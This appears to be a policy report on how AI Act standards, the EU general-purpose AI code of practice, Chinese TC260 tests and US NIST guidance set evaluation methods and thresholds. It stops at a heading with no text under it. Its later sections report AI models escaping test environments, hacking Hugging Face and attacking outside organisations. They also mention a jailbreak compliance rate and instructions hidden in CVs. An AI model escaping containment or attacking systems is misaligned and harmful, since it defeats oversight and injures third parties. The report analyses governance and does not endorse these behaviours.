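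The cybersecurity draft covers solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", according to the scope published by CEN. The scope takes this wording from the Act and adds nothing to it. Some providers may not need this standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that a system can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

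It is harder to tell what the standards on bias and accuracy will specify. CEN calls the bias draft "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems", which may mean it contains metrics. CEN-CENELEC describe the accuracy part as requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a numerical threshold.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission had already criticised the drafts' level of detail in its February 2025 review. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) singles out two criteria from the checklist that Commission officials used: the mandatory clauses must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the risk assessment must be complete. A clause that lets each provider choose its own threshold is hard to reconcile with the first criterion unless the standard also specifies how to choose it.

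The review had also criticised how the drafts fitted together, and the 2026 drafts are better in some respects. For example, the logging draft takes its definitions of harm and hazard from the risk management draft, so a provider doesn't need two hazard lists.

In a 2024 report, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre described what the standards should contain. It wanted a few horizontal requirements, which apply to AI systems of every kind in every sector, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. But it also wanted the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to help a provider choose tests and measures for a particular use. Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible to do both.

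They prefer the Commission's first standardisation request, from 2023, which was more practical on this point. In it, the Commission accepted that a standard cannot cover every purpose, but expected it to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. A provider would then choose from a list of recognised tests, and an authority could ask why it had not chosen the stricter ones. Tamponi and colleagues found that the robustness standards JTC 21 was planning in 2025 did not yet meet even that expectation.

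### Why metrics and thresholds involve value judgements

Robustness has no single test because it depends on what might go wrong. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used neural networks to detect disease in medical images. In one, on kidney cancer, the researchers altered the images to fool the system, using six kinds of attack at three strengths. In the other, on tuberculosis, they trained the system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States to see whether it would work on different patients. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other. If a standard says only that the provider must test for robustness, the provider can choose the test its system is more likely to pass.

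Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the limits of accuracy as a metric with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is also right 99.8% of the time. A better metric would count missed cancers separately from false alarms. But the provider then has to decide how many healthy people it may send for unnecessary examinations to find one more cancer. It can use statistics to work out how many missed cancers and false alarms each choice would produce, but not to determine which balance is acceptable.

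The acceptance threshold raises the same problem. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the right comparison with a human doctor depends on how the hospital uses the software. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should outperform dermatologists, but a lower score may be enough if it only gives general practitioners an extra opinion. The researchers expect the accuracy standard to help providers follow a procedure without settling such questions, which would leave the hard choices to providers and later to the authorities.

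The usual objection is that a horizontal standard cannot set numbers for every use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept this themselves, writing that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across so many applications. They are right that a single threshold cannot work, because the tolerable error rate depends on the use.

However, a horizontal standard could require much more without setting a universal pass mark. It could require the provider to include enough people from each affected group in its tests to detect a difference of a stated size. It could also require the provider to report the uncertainty of every score, compare the system with the procedure it replaces, and file its criteria with someone outside the company before the test. These rules would work in any sector, and they would make it much easier to spot a metric chosen because it favors the provider.

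The numbers would have to come from sector standards. Like Bisconti and Galisai, Tamponi and colleagues propose two layers of standards. They would also add a repository of tests and benchmarks, which the standards bodies would keep up to date and to which providers could propose new methods. The repository would help testing keep up with changes in AI. But providers would again be suggesting the tests they have to pass, and a method added without a public enquiry or citation would carry no presumption of conformity.

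The Digital Omnibus makes sector standards more likely for some products. The Commission must now request joint standards under Article 40, which could include one for AI in medical devices. The Omnibus also removes AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements and has the Commission write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation by August 2028. Neither change helps with hiring, education or credit scoring, because these uses have no product law of their own.

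### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for office jobs, and employers interview only those near the top. The company wants to follow the Act and the drafts carefully. The test figures below are invented.

The company begins by listing the hazards of the hiring software. The risk management draft requires it to consider the software's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. The company lists four hazards: the software may rank qualified older applicants too low, it may penalise career breaks, applicants may hide instructions in their CVs to raise their ranking, and employers may automatically reject people without looking at their applications. Another company might list ten hazards or leave out career breaks. The Act requires companies to cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but does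 not list the hazards of hiring software.

Next, the company needs an acceptance criterion for each hazard. For age, it requires the result for applicants aged 50 and over to be at least 80% of the result for younger applicants. It borrows this figure from a rule of thumb that US agencies use to detect race and sex discrimination in hiring. EU equality law sets no fixed percentage, so the company could have chosen 70% or 90%.

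It then has to decide which result to compare. Its test produces these figures:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Applicants the software shortlists | 300 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants it shortlists | 240 | 45 |

The software can pass or fail on the same data, depending on the metric. If the metric is the share of all applicants who reach the shortlist, the rates are 30% for younger people and 25% for older ones. The second rate is 83% of the first, so the software passes. If the metric counts only *qualified* applicants, the rates are 60% and 45%. The ratio falls to 75%, so the software fails.

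The second metric fits the hazard better, since the company set out to find qualified older applicants whom the software ranks too low. But it relies on knowing who is qualified. A laboratory can confirm an HIV infection, whereas this company probably has to use past decisions by recruiters, who may also have undervalued older people. If they did, the test would count some of the software's mistakes as correct answers.

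The sample also has only 100 qualified older applicants, so the true score for this group could be anywhere from about 35% to 55% (at 95% confidence). The ratio between the two groups could then be as low as 60% or as high as 94%, so the company can't be sure that its software fails. It would need about four times as many people to halve this uncertainty. The company also decides whether the whole range must lie above 80% or only the middle of it, which is a much weaker test.

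Testing for ethnic bias is also difficult because EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

To test robustness, the company rewrites some CVs without changing the applicants' qualifications. It replaces job titles with synonyms, changes the layout and hides instructions in white text. The company chooses these kinds of changes itself, and also sets its own limit that no rewritten CV may move more than five places in a list of 100.

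Finally, it writes the test report. The Act's rules on technical documentation require it to name its metrics, justify them, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the particular groups on which it intends the system to be used. Someone responsible must date and sign the report. The numbers in the example come from the following sources:

| Number | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Four hazards | The company, following the draft's process |
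| Minimum ratio of 80% | The company |
| 1,000 younger and 200 older applicants | The company, although the Act requires representative data |
| Confidence level of 95% | The company |
| Limit of five places | The company |
| Keeping logs for at least six months | The Act; the logging draft can require longer |
| Keeping technical documentation for ten years | The Act |
| Reporting most serious incidents within 15 days | The Act |

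The Act sets numerical requirements only for records and deadlines, and the company sets every threshold that decides whether the software passes. This will remain so unless the finished standards on accuracy and bias include some thresholds.

The duty to set thresholds in advance limits the company less than it might seem, because developers test software throughout development. By the time of the official test, the company probably knows roughly how its software will score and can set a threshold just below that. A market surveillance authority could ask for the earlier results, but it would first have to suspect that they exist.

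Once the Commission has cited the risk management standard, the presumption of conformity will make the authority's job harder, because the standard sets no numerical threshold that the company could have failed to meet. Unless the authority challenges the standard itself, it will have to show that the company had poor reasons for choosing 80%.

### Late standards and the new deadlines

The EU postponed these duties, so none of them has applied to the company yet. In the Council of the EU document of September 2025, JTC 21 said the standards were late because they were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards.

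In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also points to disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. He calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the field has seen. Its size makes the standards more representative, but it also means more comments to resolve. At its November 2025 plenary, JTC 21 received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

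Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun to apply. It postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027, for hiring and other sensitive uses, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

In the preamble, the European Union legislature cites delays in standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and the setting up of the national authorities that had to supervise the rules. Even if JTC 21 had finished its standards on time, some providers would have had no working authority to deal with.

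The Commission originally proposed that the duties start after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. The adopted regulation fixes the dates. This is better for the public, since a committee can no longer postpone the law by missing its own deadlines, but providers may again have to comply without all the standards.

CEN plans to publish its risk management standard on 30 March 2027 and its logging standard on 30 May 2027. Both dates fall after the Commission's current request expires on 28 February, but they leave several months for assessment and citation before the duties start in December. The accuracy standard is less likely to be ready in time. EN 18286 was cited almost a year after its public enquiry began. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would have to go to enquiry by about the middle of December 2026, only four months after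 the project began, to be cited before the duties start.

The postponement also affects systems sold before the new dates. Under the Act's transitional rule, the duties apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. The Omnibus makes clear that a provider may keep selling units of the same type and model. If the hiring company launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers without ever running the tests that Article 9 requires. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. Other systems could stay exempt for years if left unchanged, but retraining every few months could end the exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change.

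## Evaluation duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act has required providers to test the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, more than two years before its postponed duties for hiring software are due to apply. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies build their products on it. CEN and CENELEC have no harmonised standard for testing these models. Most large providers instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which describes how to test for catastrophic risk but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

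### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal definition appears in *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. A systemic risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's wide reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The definition includes both catastrophic and less severe risks.

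Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A chip that performs a thousand trillion of these per second would need over 300 years to do that many. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

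Developers can calculate the computation used to train a model before testing it, so it is a convenient first filter, but only a rough guide to danger. A company can train a small model on a larger model's answers and pass on much of its ability with far less computation. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, based partly on its number of users, autonomy and access to tools, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. A provider whose model is above the threshold can also contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

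### Article 55 and the missing protocols

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four extra duties:

1. Evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
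4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

The first duty relies on agreed test methods, which exist for the strength of metals but barely exist for dangerous capabilities. Testers share some tools, such as Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute for running evaluations. They also share some task sets, such as Cybench, which contains 40 hacking exercises. But a complete protocol would also specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, how much effort testers put into their prompts and how they score partial success. Two companies can run the same 40 exercises and report very different results if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten.

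A provider therefore can't comply with the phrase literally. The code of practice instead gives general rules on how to test well.

### Standards are allowed but postponed

The Commission may ask a standards body to write the missing protocols. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, harmonised standards can cover the duties for general-purpose models, including those in Article 55, and providers that follow the standards are presumed to meet the duties they cover. Article 40 requires the Commission to request such standards "as applicable", which gives the Commission some room to argue that it is too early.

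The Commission left these models out of its 2025 request. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the code of practice and get feedback before starting on standards. He wrote that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

It is unclear whether the European Commission has issued a request since then. Its guidance on AI standards describes work only on high-risk systems and refers to the code as the tool for general-purpose models. If a request sent in December 2026 moved at the pace of EN 18286, providers would not have a cited standard until about May 2030.

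Postponing the request also postpones the fallback of common specifications, which depends on it.

### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting, according to their statement, republished by the Future of Life Institute. One of the experts was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk: one with assessing it, one with technical safeguards and one with governance. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments signed up to comment, and the chairs revised the text after each of three drafts. The final version came out on 10 July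 2025.

Unlike in JTC 21, the chairs wrote the text themselves, and nobody voted on it. Providers still had influence. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants did not. Providers could also refuse to sign, which gave the chairs a reason not to ask for much more than the main companies would accept.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Article 55 of the AI Act still binds Meta if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

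### What a signatory has to do

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the code that covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs it first writes a framework describing how it will assess and control these risks, and gives the AI Office a copy. The company then follows the steps below for each model, with lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release.

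The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The chairs settled these main hazards, whereas the provider of hiring software has to draw up its own list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. For each risk, they decide which scenarios to study and write out how the harm could happen, such as how someone with little training might use the model to obtain and grow a pathogen.

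The company must evaluate the model with methods that at least match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code's options include question sets, red teaming and studies that compare people working with and without the model. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's full abilities. They need enough time, computing power and access to do this, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Because each company chooses its own tests and writes or selects the tasks, outsiders may find it hard to compare two signatories' results on the same hazard.

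*Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.* The company compares the results with its risk tiers, which are levels of risk usually described by a capability, such as being able to guide a beginner through every step of making a known pathogen. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The code does not set the thresholds. Under Commitment 4 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), signatories specify their own acceptance criteria and then decide whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must define these criteria in advance, so they cannot loosen them just before a release.

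METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for companies, includes example tiers. In the cyberattack tier, the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards if the model can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication by itself. METR says that the code does not prescribe this language and that developers can change it.

Suppose a model can break into an ordinary firm's network but not into a power grid's control system. A company that set its tier at breaking into ordinary firms would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, while a competitor that set its tier at breaking into power grids could release an equally capable model without those safeguards. The AI Office could challenge the competitor's tier, because the code requires companies to justify their tiers, but it has no official figure to compare it with.

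The company must also choose independent external evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. It does not need them if the model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. The second exception is reasonable while so few people have the necessary skills, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

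The company sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the day of release. Under the code, the report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the test involved. The company must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

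### What following the code is worth in law

Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The European Commission calls the presumption of conformity "unique to harmonised standards", so following the code does not shift the burden of proof in the same way.

| | Code of practice | Cited harmonised standard | Provider's own method |
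|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent chairs whom the Commission appointed | A committee of a European standards body | The provider |
| Legal effect | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity | None until the Commission has assessed it |
| What happens in a dispute | The Commission can find a breach without rebutting a presumption | The Commission has to show that the provider applied the standard badly or that the standard falls short | The provider has to show that its method is adequate |
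| Formal objection procedure | None | Open to member states and the European Parliament | None |
| Available for Article 55 | Yes | No | Yes |

In practice, the first two columns differ less than they appear to. The Commission has endorsed the code and would struggle to justify fining a company that had followed it fully. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. But the most important commitments contain words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so a company can believe that it has followed the code while the AI Office thinks that the company's tiers are far too high.

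### How the AI Office can check

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that made it. In November 2026, The Future Society and two other non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their models. Their open letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

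The AI Office prefers to start informally. Its first tool, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), is the "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials and a provider go through open questions. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. The taskforce can help companies interpret vague clauses consistently, but it does not carry out inspections.

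Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has also had formal powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

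The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows the Commission to demand far more access than an ordinary customer has. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the provider may have to give access to its source code, the computers that host the model and the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have.

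The AI Office can also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them. This lets the AI Office use secret tasks, which would be hard to accommodate in a harmonised standard.

When deciding who may act as an independent expert under the regulation, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not ban such contracts. A ban would exclude many of the people who know how to do the tests, because specialist evaluators often work for several of the leading companies. The provider under evaluation can object to the choice of expert.

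If the Commission has preliminary evidence of an infringement and sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. In ordinary proceedings that may lead to a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

None of these rules sets a test method or a pass mark. The implementing regulation specifies who may test and what they may see, and the AI Office chooses the tests case by case. A provider therefore cannot know in advance which result would lead the Commission to act.

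The AI Office also has limited resources. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, it employs about 125 people, and the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The right to inspect a model's weights is less useful if another government can delay the inspection. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to strengthen its testing, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

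### The first uses of these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety and security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

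The AI Office faced a harder case after two incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as an investigation. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had had in the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

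Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the mildest of the Commission's formal powers, and the only one it has publicly confirmed using in these cases so far.

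The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, think the law leaves a gap here.

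The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But legislators presumably wrote the testing rule with planned trials in mind, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The Commission's position looks strongest if a company's released models were involved, or if the incident exposed faults that also affect how the company assesses those models, but the EU courts may have to decide.

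### Should the code become a standard?

Legal certainty is the most obvious reason to start work on a standard. Providers that followed it would get a presumption of conformity, and companies that refused to sign the code would have an official text to follow. The AI Office could assess each company against something firmer than the company's own framework. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary code when its commitments become expensive. It could ignore a standard too, but it would then have to defend its alternative against the published standard.

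Wider participation is a more doubtful reason. Article 40 asks standards writers to ensure balanced representation of interests, and governments would gain the right to object formally. But the code attracted far more participants than JTC 21 has, and its working documents were easier to follow because the chairs published or circulated every draft. A standard would give governments more formal rights but might not bring in more consumers, researchers or specialists in biological weapons.

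The Commission's reasons for waiting are mostly practical. Tests that challenge today's models may be useless in three years, and Bertuzzi mentions that technological advances could make the standards less relevant. Many of the most informative tests are also still experimental, so a standard could leave them out. The chairs' text can refer generally to the state of the art, and companies have to keep up as it changes.

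Moving quickly carries a less obvious risk. If JTC 21 copied the code's approach, the standard would let each company set its own tiers and then protect the result with a presumption of conformity. The AI Office would then face the same difficulty as an authority that doubts a hiring company's thresholds. The standard would be an improvement for the public only if it contained more than the code does.

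Waiting also has a drawback, because companies are writing their frameworks and choosing their tiers now, and by 2030 the leading ones could present theirs to a standards committee as established practice.

The Commission could avoid some of this by requesting standards for a few narrow subjects and leaving out the tiers. One standard could set a common format for reporting evaluations, including the number of attempts, the tools used and the effort spent on prompts. Another could specify how to isolate a model during a dangerous test and when to stop the test. The code's methods for measuring risk are still changing, but a rule to keep hacking tests off real companies' computers would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

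## How China and the United States tie standards to AI evaluation

A Chinese national standard for generative AI requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The list does not include loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, laws in California, New York and Illinois name catastrophic hazards, but developers choose the tests and decide which results are acceptable.

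### TC260 and the Chinese state

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's cybersecurity standards. It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which is part of the government's market regulator. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, help lead the committee, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. The authorities that apply a standard therefore also help write it, whereas the European Commission only observes JTC 21.

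The preface to the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, lists 41 drafting organisations. Of these, 23 are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others are universities and state bodies, such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Chinese developers, like European ones, therefore help write the tests they must pass. Anyone can look up the organisations and main drafters behind the Chinese standard, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish this information for JTC 21.

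The letters in a Chinese standard's number show its legal status. Firms may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory national standard, marked GB, but they may choose whether to follow a recommended one, marked GB/T. China made its 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content mandatory, but a catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists its safety requirements as recommended.

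### The test rules

The requirements first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document that TC260 could release without the full procedure for a national standard. The committee issued a draft in October 2023 and the final text on 29 February 2024. The national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect that November.

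Both versions have the provider build banks of test questions, draw a random sample and count the acceptable answers:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
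| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% are acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% are acceptable |

The first test has to be run more than once on samples of at least 1,000 questions. People judge the answers in one round, and software searches them for keywords or classifies them in the others. The provider should update all the question banks monthly.

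The third test exists because a model could pass the second by refusing every sensitive question. The model has to answer harmless questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A provider can block some of the bad answers before users see them, so a 10% failure rate in the test does not mean that one in ten answers reaching the public is harmful. The test also uses questions designed to provoke bad answers, and ordinary users ask such questions less often.

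An overall pass rate can hide a complete failure on one risk. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 on each of the others. Twenty questions are 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a model that disclosed trade secrets in reply to every question on that risk would lose about one percentage point and could still pass easily. The EU's rules for HIV test kits avoid this problem by setting separate requirements for each type of the virus.

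The provider also writes the questions and the rules for judging the answers. TC260 has fixed the pass mark, but a provider can raise its score by asking easier questions, so two companies could both report 92% after tests of very different difficulty.

The 2025 standard is less strict than the table suggests. It requires the 90% mark, using the Chinese equivalent of "shall", but the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The list of 31 risks is in another such appendix, although the 2024 document made its list binding on anyone who claimed to follow that document. A provider could therefore argue that the standard requires a score of 90% but only suggests how to measure it.

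### How registration makes the standard binding

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits most public chatbots. The article does not specify what the assessment should contain. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, described TC260-003 as a clear standard for this assessment.

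TC260 told providers to assess themselves against its document when they file, and to submit the report. They could hire an outside assessor or do the work in-house. If they did it in-house, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the work had to sign the report. The 2025 standard again says that it supports filing and registration.

A provider can, in principle, use its own method. Under the 2024 document, it had to explain the method in detail and prove that it achieved the same safety effect. An EU provider that ignores a harmonised standard is in a similar position, except that the Chinese provider must satisfy the regulator before launch.

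The regulator still has considerable discretion. A report may conclude that the service only partly meets the requirements, and TC260-003 does not specify whether the regulator must then refuse the filing. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's 2025 text, doubts that authorities can fully enforce the text's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

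### Which hazards the Chinese tests cover

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, including breaches of intellectual property rights
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and their physical or mental health
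- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information

These headings could cover some dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, which an assessor might count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But the provider does not have to ask the model about nerve agents, and the method does not measure whether the instructions would work. The tests also cover only what a model writes, so they would miss an AI agent that copied itself to another computer while giving acceptable answers.

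In 2024, TC260 included a sentence in its general provisions telling providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these hazards, and the body of the 2025 standard omits the sentence.

Chinese policy has since gone further than this standard. Version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses both loss of control of AI and its misuse to develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and sets no pass mark. TC260 is preparing other AI standards, but it is unclear whether any will include tests for these risks.

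### Federal standards policy in the United States

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use standards from private, voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that departs from this policy must give its reasons to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's Circular A-119, a consensus body should be open, balance the interests involved, follow fair procedures and allow appeals.

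An agency can give a private standard the force of law by naming it in a regulation without reprinting it, a practice called incorporation by reference. The agency normally takes public comments on the proposed regulation first, so people outside the standards body can object before the standard binds anyone. The regulation covers only the edition it names, so the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a later one.

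Congress does sometimes make a private standard compulsory, as it did in 2008 with the toy safety standard ASTM F963. New editions of that standard take effect automatically unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that they do not improve safety.

Nobody has used either route for tests of catastrophic risk from AI. An agency would need a statute that lets it require such tests, and Congress has not passed one. The agency would also need a finished consensus standard to cite.

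### What NIST has published

NIST's work on AI evaluation is voluntary. Much of it comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department created in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and can also test models that anyone can download. It cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

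The publications differ in how directly they deal with dangerous capabilities:

- *Managing misuse risk.* A second draft of NIST's guidelines on this subject, from January 2025, covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse of foundation models. It advises developers to decide in advance how much misuse risk they would find unacceptable, and leaves the level to them.
- *Automated benchmarks.* In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to running these tests on language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people need other methods.
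- *Statistics.* A report from February 2026 explains how to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores, including the difference between a score on particular questions and likely performance on similar ones.

NIST also runs a "zero drafts" project, in which its staff write preliminary texts and offer them to private standards bodies as starting points. One of these texts, which NIST outlined in July 2025, covers AI testing and evaluation. The project gives NIST, a government agency, early influence over texts that private experts will finish.

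In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests after testers applied a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. There was no agreed acceptance criterion for deciding whether either rate was too high for release, so the results had no legal consequence of their own, although they could inform a customer or embarrass a developer.

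### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

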